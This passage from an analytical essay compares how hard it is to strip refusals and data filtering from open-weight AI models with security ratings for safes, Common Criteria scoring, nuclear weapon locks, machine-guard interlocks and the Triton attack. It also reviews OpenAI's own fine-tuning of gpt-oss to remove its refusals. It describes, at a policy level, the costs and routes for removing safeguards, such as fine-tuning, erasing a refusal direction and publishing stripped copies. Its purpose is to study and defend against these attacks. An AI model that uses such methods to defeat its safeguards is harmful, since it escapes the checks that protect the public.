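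The European standard combines time and tools in a single number. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), which adopts the European text of 2012, gives the formula:

resistance value = (minutes of work × tool coefficient) + basic values of the tools

The tool coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that might reveal the burglar. For safes it ranges from 5 to 15 per minute. The basic value reflects how hard a tool is to obtain, carry and use, including the skill required. If the testers use several tools, they apply the highest coefficient to all the working time.

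If testers open a safe in ten minutes with small screwdrivers, which have a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 0, the safe scores 10 × 5 + 0 = 50. If they need ten minutes with a medium-sized gas torch, which has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 28, the safe scores 10 × 10 + 28 = 128, plus a few points for parts such as the nozzle. The second safe scores higher for the same ten minutes because a burglar would have to bring a torch and risk someone smelling the smoke. To reach grade III, a safe must score at least 120 before the testers get the door open or cut a large hole, and at least 80 before they cut a small one. For grade V, which international banks generally require according to the Malaysian edition, these minimums rise to 270 and 180.

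The testers study the manufacturer's drawings and choose the tools and methods they expect to give the lowest score. They may try exploratory attacks first. The clock runs mainly while a tool is touching the safe, so thinking and resting don't count. The standard therefore warns that a real burglary is likely to take considerably longer than the test.

Researchers probably overestimate the effort needed to break an AI model's defences, because they may spend a few weeks attacking a defence, while people who download the model can spend years looking for an easier method.

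A single score can also hide a weakness to one kind of attack. A US rule on storing controlled drugs, *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets separate minimums for different kinds of attack on the same safe or cabinet. In the 2002 edition, it had to withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry, 30 man-minutes of secret entry and 20 man-hours of lock manipulation. The minimum was lowest for forced entry, which makes the most noise. A developer could similarly report separate figures for fine-tuning a model and for editing its weights without training.

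Measuring a safe's resistance in minutes is useful because a guard or the police may interrupt the break-in. Nobody interrupts a person working on a downloaded model at home, so an hour of resistance, which would be excellent for a safe, gives an open-weight model very little protection. An hour could matter inside a company that watches for unusual use of its weights.

### The Common Criteria score

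Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products such as smart cards and operating systems. Its evaluators estimate the "attack potential" needed to defeat a product by scoring five factors and adding up the points. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) sets out the points and sorts the totals into bands: Basic (0 to 9), Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

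Time covers finding the weakness and working out the attack as well as carrying it out. Expertise means general skill in the field, while knowledge of the target means information about this particular product, which may be public or known to only a few people at the company. Opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access, how many copies of the product the attack uses up, and the risk of detection. The last factor is equipment.

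The table applies the factors to three ways of getting a model without its safeguards. The points are rough estimates for illustration. The last column assumes that a biologist and a machine-learning engineer could teach a filtered model the missing material within two months, which nobody has shown.

| Factor | Possible points | Download a stripped copy | Remove refusals from an undefended open model | Retrain a filtered open model |
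|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few people) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built kinds) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 57 | 0 | 3 | 15 |

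Downloading a copy whose refusals have already been removed takes no skill and hardly any time, so it scores 0. Removing refusals from an undefended model scores 3, because it takes a person with some training who can follow a published method. The filtered model scores 15, in the Moderate band. If one expert could do the work in a month, it would score only 10.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, access scores 0 because it is unlimited. If the developer has also described the safeguard publicly, knowledge of the target scores 0 too, and the whole score has to come from the other three factors, which are time, expertise and equipment. An attack that took experts from several fields four months would score 21, which is in the High band.

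When the developer keeps a model private, the attacker's opportunity and knowledge of the safeguard's design count toward the score again. An attack that needs a month of access to the weights scores 10 points for opportunity, and logging can make it hard to go a month undetected. Keeping the safeguard's design secret can add up to 11 points for an outsider but adds none for an engineer who helped build it.

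Common Criteria warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published one such adaptation in 2023, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*. A version for language models would probably need a factor for training data, since none of the five existing factors covers the difficulty of finding text with the missing facts. The factors can also substitute for one another, as when a more skilled attacker needs less time.

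The scheme leaves motivation out of the five factors because it is hard to estimate the likelihood of an attack from someone's motivation. Motivation still matters indirectly, since a determined attacker will acquire more skill and better equipment.

As when tamper resistance is defined in training updates, the result depends on the easiest successful attack. A product claimed to resist attackers in the High band fails if a single attack with a score of 21 defeats it, even if it withstands all others. Weaknesses can also combine to make a product less resistant than any one of them would alone, since one may make another easier to exploit.

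### Engines and ordinary tools

Many engines have settings that affect how much they pollute, and an owner may want to change them. The US government has to decide which of these settings a manufacturer can treat as fixed. An older rule, reproduced by FindLaw, exempted any setting that was permanently sealed or "not normally accessible using ordinary tools", but it did not specify how much time or money an attempt to change the setting could take.

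The newer rule, 40 CFR 1068.50, gives numbers. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, it applies from model year 2027 and is optional for earlier engines. A mechanical setting counts as "practically adjustable" if someone can change it within these limits:

| Engine power | Person | Tools | Time | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 kW | Typical user | Ordinary tools, such as screwdrivers, pliers and electric drills | 15 minutes | $30 |
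| 30 to 560 kW | Qualified mechanic | The same, plus other hand tools and supplies sold in shops or online | 60 minutes | $60 |
| Above 560 kW | Qualified mechanic | Any available tools and supplies | 60 minutes | No limit |

The costs are in 2020 dollars and leave out labour and tools. The time covers reaching and changing the setting, but not shopping for parts or testing the result.

If an engine setting is practically adjustable, the engine has to meet the emission limits across the whole range that people can reach, not just at the factory setting. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to test a model without its refusals whenever someone could remove them within the rule's limits on effort. The computing needed to remove refusals from a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5, far below the $60 allowed for parts on a medium-sized engine.

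The rule also excludes some "extraordinary measures", such as taking off the cylinder head or making a special tool to get past the manufacturer's protection. But buying the tool doesn't count as extraordinary if it is sold in shops or online. An adjustment that most mechanics couldn't make can therefore become practical when one of them starts selling the tool. The same happens when a researcher works out how to defeat a new safeguard and someone else turns the method into a program that anyone can run.

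A setting also doesn't count as adjustable if any change that affects emissions would make the engine run badly enough for the operator to notice. This exemption resembles the limit on lost ability in tests of AI models.

The rule sets no limits on time or cost for software settings. A setting counts as adjustable if an experienced mechanic can change it with any available tool, including devices that alter computer code. It doesn't count if the manufacturer restricts access with a password or encryption and keeps the password or key from spreading. Published weights would count as adjustable, because anyone can change them without a password. An encrypted model that runs only on approved hardware would not count until someone extracted the key.

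If engines already in use turn out to be adjustable, the government can also correct its judgement by requiring the manufacturer to treat the setting as adjustable in a later model year. An AI developer can likewise improve its next model, but copies of the old one stay in circulation.

### The price of 10,000 steps

The longest resistance that anyone has reported for data filtering is 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. To convert this into money, start with a common estimate of the computation needed for training:

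operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. For the model with 6.9 billion weights, this gives:

6 × 6,900,000,000 × 300,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A modern data-centre chip can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so one chip would need about 31,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. If renting the chip costs $3 an hour, the attack costs about $26.

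The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack. By the same estimate, it would take one chip 1.8 years and cost about $47,000. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtering used 80 chips for about a day and a half, which is more than 300 times the attacker's nine chip-hours.

The test cost $26, and the safeguard was still holding when the test ended, so defeating it this way would cost more, though nobody knows how much more. But an attacker willing to spend $2,600 could train on 100 times as much text, if that much useful text existed. The cost of computing power alone would stop very few people from attacking a model of this size.

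The calculation leaves out the work of finding and preparing the training text. An attacker has to know which papers matter, get hold of them and notice what is missing from them. Suppose a biologist and an engineer each spend 80 hours on this over two weeks, at $100 an hour. Their time is worth $16,000, about 600 times the cost of the computing.

Failed attempts also cost money. With 40 trials to find good settings, as in the TamperBench experiments, the long attack would cost about $1,000. Some runs might be much shorter, because an attacker can abandon a bad one early.

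Larger models cost more to retrain. With a trillion weights, the same 300 million tokens would take about 145 times as much computation, or roughly $3,800 at the same price. The model would also be too large for one chip, and spreading the work over many chips takes more skill. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers the cost.

These sums apply to putting knowledge into a model, and removing refusals is much cheaper.

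### The cheapest alternative

An attacker wants help with a task and usually doesn't care which model provides it. If a safeguard is expensive to remove, the attacker can look for the same help elsewhere. This sets a ceiling on how much the safeguard can add to the attacker's costs:

added cost ≤ cost of the cheapest alternative that is good enough

Suppose one company releases a model whose refusals cost $1 million to remove, and another releases an equally capable model whose refusals cost $5 to remove. An attacker with no preference between them will spend the $5, so the first company's work protects its own model but leaves the attacker no worse off.

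Instead of removing a model's safety constraints, an attacker could use another open-weight model, a closed model they know how to trick, a stolen copy, or a willing human expert. Training a new model is normally one of the most expensive alternatives, so its cost limits what is worth spending on removal only when the others are unavailable. For the filtered model with 6.9 billion weights, that limit would be about $47,000 plus the cost of data and staff.

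In practice, getting a model of this kind with the missing biology takes almost no effort. O'Brien and colleagues published the unfiltered version alongside the filtered ones so that other researchers could compare them, and anyone can download it. This does little harm, since the models are weaker than others of their size, but it shows that retraining a model can take much more effort than getting the same ability another way.

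The limit on how much effort a safeguard can add for an attacker is higher when the model can do something no other available model can. A safeguard on the most capable open-weight model could force attackers to use a weaker one. That advantage lasts until somebody releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The limit also rises if all the leading developers adopt a strong safeguard, but a single company can lower it again by releasing a model without one.

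Some attackers care which model they use. An employee who wants to alter the model inside a company's products gains nothing from downloading a different one. The employee's easiest alternative must involve that same model, so a safeguard could add more effort than it would for an attacker who can use any model.

### One success can serve everyone

Someone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the altered weights for everyone else to copy, so others don't have to repeat the work. If the removal costs $1 million and 10,000 people use the result, the cost averages $100 per user, though most of them pay nothing because the person who removed the safeguards has already paid.

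Copying also removes the need for skill and training data, which were the largest requirements for retraining a filtered model. Common Criteria recognizes that freely distributed attack tools can make up for a lack of expertise. Someone using a stripped copy still needs a computer or hosted service that can run it, and has to trust that the copy works as advertised.

A developer therefore has to consider the chance that anyone at all succeeds, which can be high even if each group's chance is low. Suppose 300 groups try to remove a safeguard and each has a 1% chance. The chance that one group fails is 0.99, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, so:

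chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

To keep the overall chance below 5%, the developer would have to hold each group's chance to about 1 in 6,000.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that one group's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. They probably aren't, because all the groups are attacking the same safeguard. Suppose there is a 70% chance that none of them can defeat the safeguard, and a 30% chance that it has a flaw that each group finds with a probability of one in 30. Each group's overall chance of success is still 1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now about 30%. In the extreme case where all the groups succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1%.

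Groups can also build on partial results that others publish, which raises their chances of success.

Not every group that succeeds will publish the altered model. A criminal group might keep it for its own use or sell access to it, and a government would probably keep it secret. If only one success in ten leads to publication, each of the 300 groups has a 0.1% chance of both succeeding and publishing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the altered model becomes public is then about 26%.

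## Nuclear locks, machine guards and plant safety controllers

People who work with nuclear weapons, factory machines and chemical plants have to get close to them, so engineers have to prevent accidents without stopping the work. They also have to consider that a worker or an intruder might remove the safeguards on purpose.

### Preventing an accidental detonation

American nuclear weapons have one set of devices to prevent accidental detonation and another to prevent unauthorised use. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, limits the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million for each accident, such as a plane crash.

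To meet these limits, designers put the parts that trigger the weapon inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Current can get in only through switches called stronglinks, and each weapon has two. One responds to a particular pattern of electrical pulses, which a person has to enter because the weapon must not store it. The other responds to a different pattern, which the weapon's sensors supply when they detect the expected flight path. Lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce either pattern.

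Some other essential parts, called weaklinks, are designed to fail early. One example is a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weaklinks fail before the stronglinks or the barrier does, so the weapon cannot detonate.

Designers assume that a single stronglink will fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the chance that an accident defeats both is at most:

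1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This multiplication doesn't apply to sabotage, because someone who knows both patterns can send both. The government has usually left the patterns unclassified, which suggests that it doesn't rely on them to keep people out. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that the signals come from outside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, so someone could presumably fake them.

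### The coded lock

The permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to protect against deliberate misuse. Before these locks existed, American inspectors visited allied airfields in Europe where planes stood ready with nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one German airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. The sentry told the inspectors he would shoot a pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

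According to Bellovin, the main purpose of PALs was to keep American control over weapons held by allies, not to stop rogue American generals. They also let the army place weapons near the West German border, where Soviet forces might capture them or a desperate junior officer might fire one without orders.

Someone without the code can try to guess it or bypass the lock. Some early locks had four-digit codes, and a person testing one code per second could try all 10,000 in less than three hours. Later locks, with six-digit and then twelve-digit codes, disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If a six-digit lock allowed ten attempts, the chance of guessing the code would be 1 in 100,000.

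Bypassing the lock was the harder problem for designers. They attached the first electronic locks to the weapon's wiring, but soon realised that an intruder could connect wires around them. They then moved the lock deep inside the weapon, so that bypassing it would require taking the weapon apart and reassembling it. Some later weapons also have a protective skin, and piercing it damages the weapon so badly that only the factory can repair it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) confirms that some weapons have systems that may detect tampering and disable critical parts, and mentions a way for authorised people to disable a warhead by command.

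Opinions differ on how strong this protection is. In 1987 the researchers Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported a belief that even someone with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. The 1996 manual describes the locks only as a way to "delay" unauthorised acts. The designs are secret, so outsiders can't check either claim. In the abstract for the conference talk *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) promised only to "speculate" about how the locks work.

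Someone can get around a permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, by guessing the code or bypassing the lock. Looking for a jailbreak is like guessing the code, and erasing a model's refusal direction is like bypassing the lock. PAL designers expected both attacks and considered bypassing the more serious threat.

### Eight zeros

A lock also works only if the people who operate it cooperate. According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, the Air Force used 00000000 as the secret code for launching America's nuclear missiles for years, until 1977.

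Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military, in reply to the House Armed Services Committee, denied that anyone had ever used the code 00000000 to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) answered with passages from the Air Force's technical manuals. The 1973 manual specifies that the code switches in the launch centre "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has no step for changing them. The 1978 checklist includes one. Blair also quotes the official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. The history describes a 1977 project to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with their orders.

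The manuals are good evidence that the code was all zeros, though the military still disputes this. The official history is even better evidence that, until 1977, the launch crews already had the code they needed. This matters more, because it means the lock gave no protection against the crews themselves, whatever the digits were.

Bellovin explains that the story about the zeros concerns the switches in the launch centre that controlled the missile, although people often tell it about PALs, the locks inside warheads that prevent a detonation. The zeros therefore don't show that anyone set a PAL to an obvious code.

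Bellovin wrote in 2004 that the zeros didn't particularly surprise him, because the Pentagon was very worried that a faulty lock or procedure would prevent it from using its weapons in a war. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, November 2025) responds to someone who had explained the zeros entirely by this need for availability, which Bellovin thought was only part of the reason. Many senior generals disliked President Kennedy, whose administration decided to install the locks, and took the decision as a sign that he distrusted the military. The people in charge of the missiles therefore had both a practical and a political reason to make the lock easy to open.

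The older protection against a rogue officer required two people to turn two keys, several metres apart, within a few seconds of each other. According to Bellovin's reading, every launch officer worked out how to do it alone with a spoon tied to a piece of string.

Accounts of why the Air Force introduced real codes also differ. Bellovin credits Blair, who took the problem to Congress. Blair himself says the reason was staffing. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews working more frequent shifts, and decided to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty. The sleeping officer couldn't watch the other, so the command needed a technical safeguard instead.

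An AI developer could make the same mistake with its system for approving changes to model weights. If it lets engineers approve their own requests so that work never stalls, the system won't prevent any of them from changing the weights.

### Why workers defeat machine guards

Many factory machines have a guard with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Workers often defeat it by making the switch respond as if the guard were closed, for example by inserting a spare key.

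DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey that Germany's statutory accident insurers conducted between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, mostly workplace safety specialists, estimated that workers had defeated the safeguards on an average of 27.2% of machines. Workers had done so temporarily on 17.2% of machines, usually for a particular task, and permanently on 10%. A permanently defeated guard is especially dangerous because other workers may not know about it.

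An earlier German study, published in 2006, consulted about 1,000 experts and put the figure at at least 37%, according to the insurers' announcement from DGUV. The difference between the two figures doesn't show that the problem has shrunk, because DGUV's later report describes the 2006 study as covering metalworking machines, and the recent estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. Both figures are also based on opinions rather than counts, and the recent survey's respondents chose to take part.

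EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) reports an estimate that defeated machine guards cause about 10,000 work injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal.

The 2006 study examined over 200 cases, and most of the machines were recent and carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules. Old equipment therefore doesn't explain the problem. In some cases, the supplier had explained how to defeat the protection and provided the tools.

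Workers seem to defeat guards mainly because the guards get in the way of their work. In the DGUV survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting as a task for which workers most often defeat safeguards, 52.1% named setting up the machine and 51.1% named repairs. For all of these, the worker needs to watch the machine move. If it won't move with the guard open, and the manufacturer hasn't provided a safe way of doing the job, the worker has a reason to defeat the interlock.

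British research found the same pattern. *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* summarises a study of computer-controlled cutting machines for HSE, the country's workplace safety regulator. Both managers and operators regarded defeating interlocks as normal, although the study was small and may not represent the whole industry. According to *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*, operators complained that they couldn't see the work properly, that metal shavings marked the clear panels, and that large or oddly shaped pieces didn't fit behind the guard. Some said they got more done if they could clear shavings without stopping the machine.

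Half of the people in the German survey said a manager had known about a defeated safeguard. In companies that tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had a defeated safeguard, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. These respondents were also twice as likely to report an accident caused by a defeated safeguard (36.8% against 17.9%). Tolerance may cause some of this difference, but companies with awkward machines may also have more tolerant managers and more accidents.

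### Making defeat harder and less tempting

ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks on machine guards. An amendment, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), attributed attempts to defeat interlocks mainly to shortcomings in machine design. It said that an interlock should not be open to defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", which typically means by hand or with a readily available object such as a coin, screw, needle, spare key or pair of pliers. Later editions have replaced the amendment.

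Designers could make a machine guard harder to defeat by using a coded switch that responds only to a matching part, placing the switch where nobody can reach it while the guard is open, or fixing it in place with rivets or glue. They could also program the machine to look for a switch signal that never changes, which is a sign of defeat because a working switch sends a different signal when the guard opens.

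The amendment also let designers remove the reason for defeating the interlock. For example, a machine might have a special mode for setup or fault-finding that lets workers do these jobs safely and efficiently without tricking the switch. According to the amendment, this approach can prevent defeat entirely.

Later editions gave motivation more prominence. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, an interlock supplier's guide, explains that the 2013 edition required designers to minimise the motivation to defeat an interlock and gave them a four-step process for doing so. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a chapter on designing machines to minimise that motivation and an annex on the motivation itself.

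A standard that concentrates on tools like coins and pliers is meant to keep ordinary workers from defeating the guard during normal work and to give them less reason to try. It doesn't guarantee that the guard will stop an engineer with special equipment.

### When refusals get in the way

Refusals, like a badly designed machine guard, can give people a motive to remove them. For example, they hindered Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in. Customers of Abliteration, the start-up that sells models without refusals, may also have good reasons for wanting one, just as a machine operator has a good reason for wanting to see the cutting tool.

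Download figures can't show how common this motive is, because they don't distinguish security researchers from criminals. But even people with harmless motives can weaken a safeguard for everyone if they publish their methods or altered models, whereas a worker who defeats a guard affects only one machine.

A developer who reduces unnecessary refusals therefore removes a reason for skilled people to work on defeating the necessary ones. The developer might train the model to analyse malicious code for defenders while still refusing to write new attacks. This boundary is hard to draw, since a thorough analysis of an attack also helps someone who wants to repeat it. Reducing unnecessary refusals also doesn't deter people who want the harmful answers themselves. No safe mode would satisfy someone who wants to build a weapon, whereas the machine operator usually wants to finish a job uninjured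 and will accept a safe way of doing it.

### The attack on a plant's safety controllers

Refineries and chemical plants often have two sets of controllers. One runs the process, and the other, called a safety instrumented system, shuts the process down if it detects dangerous conditions.

ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a report by the US government's response team for attacks on industrial systems, explains that safety controllers are designed with a strong emphasis on reliability and predictable failure. They often have several main processors, and they check themselves and their connections for faults. Spare processors help when one breaks, because the others are unlikely to break at the same moment. This reasoning, like the reasoning for using two stronglinks in a nuclear weapon, holds only if failures happen by chance. An intruder who can reprogram the controller can make it fail even if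 every processor is working.

In 2017 intruders attacked the Schneider Electric safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they broke into the plant's computer networks, moved from there to the safety system, and installed malware, now known as Triton, designed to give them complete remote control of the controllers.

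Triton could not have caused an explosion by itself. As ICS-CERT notes, a safety system doesn't run the process, so a plant that is working normally keeps working if someone disables its safety controllers. The danger would have come from disrupting the process at the same time, or from an ordinary accident that the controllers no longer stopped. The FBI calls Triton the first attack on industrial systems that was designed to allow physical damage and loss of life if a plant became unsafe.

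The controllers had a physical protection against this, a key switch that must be in the "program" position before anyone can load new code. But Dark Reading's *Indictment against Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm* reports that some of the plant's controllers were running in that position, and that the intruders found one of them. ICS-CERT recommends using the position only when necessary, but acknowledges that plants may have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often, which makes it tempting to leave the key there.

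The attack failed because Triton contained mistakes. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intruders. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the software caused two emergency shutdowns. The controllers' fault detection saved the plant only because the attackers' errors looked like a malfunction. The attackers had intended the system to appear normal while it behaved unsafely. ICS-CERT advised readers to assume that the attackers had since fixed the mistakes.

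The FBI reports that after the failure, the attackers returned to one of the plant's file servers to find out how its staff had responded. In 2018, according to the Department of Justice, they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the systems of the company that owned them. The department has charged an employee of a research institute linked to Russia's defence ministry. The charges are allegations, but the US government has publicly attributed Triton to the institute.

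Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the controller's software in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that some plants still used older versions. The FBI also recommended an alarm that sounds whenever a controller's key is in the "program" position, and regular checks on who has the keys. These measures make it more likely that someone will notice an attempt to reprogram the controller, but they don't make it harder to reprogram.

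Testing a model's refusals only with harmless fine-tuning is like testing a plant safety controller only for processor faults. It shows little about how well the refusals would withstand a deliberate attack.

### How far the comparison with weights holds

Several features of a nuclear weapon make its lock more effective. Some have counterparts when a company keeps its model's weights private, but almost none do once people can download the weights.

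| Feature | Nuclear weapon | Weights inside a company | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed object | The lock is deep inside the weapon | Encryption and restricted software can keep most staff from reading the weights | The user can read and change every weight |
| Destruction on tampering | The weapon has to go back to the factory | The company can withhold the decryption key | The user loses one copy at most |
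| Guards who respond | Armed forces protect the weapon and try to recover it | Security staff can cut off access | Nobody is watching |
| Scarce expertise | Few people can take a weapon apart and rebuild it | Many of the staff know how to retrain a model | One expert can publish the result for everyone |
| Single physical item | A missing weapon leaves a gap | A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place | Anyone can make more copies |

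The last row weakens several of the others. Suppose a thief has a method of bypassing a lock that works 1% of the time and otherwise ruins the weapon. With one stolen weapon, the thief has a 1% chance of success. Someone with a model file and an equally unreliable method can start each attempt with a fresh copy, and would need about 100 attempts on average to succeed. A self-destructing model therefore deters an attacker much less than a weapon that ruins itself.

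The Department of Defense treats the time an intruder needs to reach a nuclear weapon as part of the weapon's protection, because the delay gives security forces longer to arrive and fight. If the intruder gets the weapon anyway, those forces must immediately try to recover it. Similarly, a company can close the connection while an intruder is still copying its weights. But once a complete copy has left the building, even finding it wouldn't show that no others exist.

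Insiders at an AI company are harder to guard against than the table suggests. Authorised access to a nuclear weapon requires at least two people to be present, each of whom understands the task and can recognise an incorrect act. This is practical because most of the soldiers who guard a weapon never have to change how it works. But engineers at an AI company change the weights as part of their daily work, and a second person may not recognise a harmful change.

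A PAL also has a simpler function than a refusal. It disables the whole weapon until someone enters the right code, and the people who store or transport the weapon don't need it to work. An open-weight model has to answer everyone's harmless questions without a code and still refuse the dangerous ones. The closest counterpart to a PAL is therefore an encrypted model, or one released without an essential part, and neither gives the user full access.

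For downloaded weights, a machine guard is a better comparison. The owner has the machine and the tools to work on it, so the manufacturer can't stop them from removing the guard. The manufacturer can make casual removal more trouble than it is worth and give honest users less reason to try. The comparison fails on inspection, because a safety inspector can visit a workshop and have a disabled guard repaired, but can't visit everyone who has downloaded a model.

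## When a delay counts as meaningful protection

A developer who publishes a model's weights must expect someone to remove its refusals. People who study open-weight releases disagree about how much the refusals should count in deciding whether to publish. Some would judge the model as if it had none. Others think the difficulty of removing them is useful because it stops people with little skill and prevents accidents. Others think the value of a delay depends entirely on how defenders use the time, and some fear that a weak safeguard does harm because people rely on it.

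### Judging a model as if it had no refusals

The American company Thinking Machines released its open-weight Inkling models in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that refusals aren't a durable safeguard, because users can remove them with further training. The company therefore based its release decision partly on tests of versions that no longer refused.

The best objection to this view is that it treats a safeguard that costs $5 to remove the same as one that costs $1 million. A developer who gets no credit for the expensive one has little reason to build it. The objection is much weaker if the testers give the attacker a fixed budget, since any safeguard that survives the attack then counts in the model's favor. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025.

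### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, suitable training material and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods.

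They first removed gpt-oss's refusals with reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. After being rewarded for complying with unsafe requests, the model refused almost none of them and could still answer difficult science questions.

They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it, with access to a web browser, on expert questions and on laboratory procedures that contained deliberate errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles.

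Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" biological capability if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below that level, so o3 served as a point of comparison.

In biology, the results depended on the test. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. But the retrained model did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite the practice. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lost to it on the others. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

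After the hacking practice, the model's scores on the hardest puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and it completed none of the attacks on simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the hardest set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might accept that many failures, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably wouldn't.

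The test also revealed a weakness in OpenAI's filtering of the training data, which had removed hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and the two did about equally well in biology. But O'Brien and colleagues succeeded with a much more thorough filter. Casper and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works may depend on the details, which developers rarely publish.

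### The argument from added risk

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before the release, the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below High. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

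The second question concerns added risk:

added risk = harm an attacker can do with the new model − harm the same attacker can do without it

If people can already download an equally capable model, the second term is nearly as large as the first, and withholding the new model protects hardly anyone. This argument depends on a fair comparison between models. Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the others. Correcting for this would make gpt-oss look less dangerous by comparison and strengthen the case for release. But they also compared the models only on test scores, and an attacker might prefer gpt-oss because it is easier to run or retrain.

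The estimate of what gpt-oss itself could do may be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training material and gave the model only simple tools. The model might have performed better in a setup that let it delegate parts of a task to copies of itself.

### A baseline that moves

Each new open model becomes part of what attackers already have, so the next developer can release something more dangerous and still report a small added risk. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50, that the best open model scores 30, and that every developer accepts an increase of up to 4 points. After n releases:

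total increase ≤ n × 4

Five releases can bring the score to 50 even if each developer accepts only a small increase. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as added risk.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's approach relied on "a moving target", the company's own framework and a decision made without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The least careful developer can therefore raise the baseline for everyone.

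The moving baseline affects only the second of OpenAI's questions. The High level is an absolute limit, so it doesn't change when a rival releases a better model. But OpenAI set that limit for itself and can change it, and other developers don't have to adopt it.

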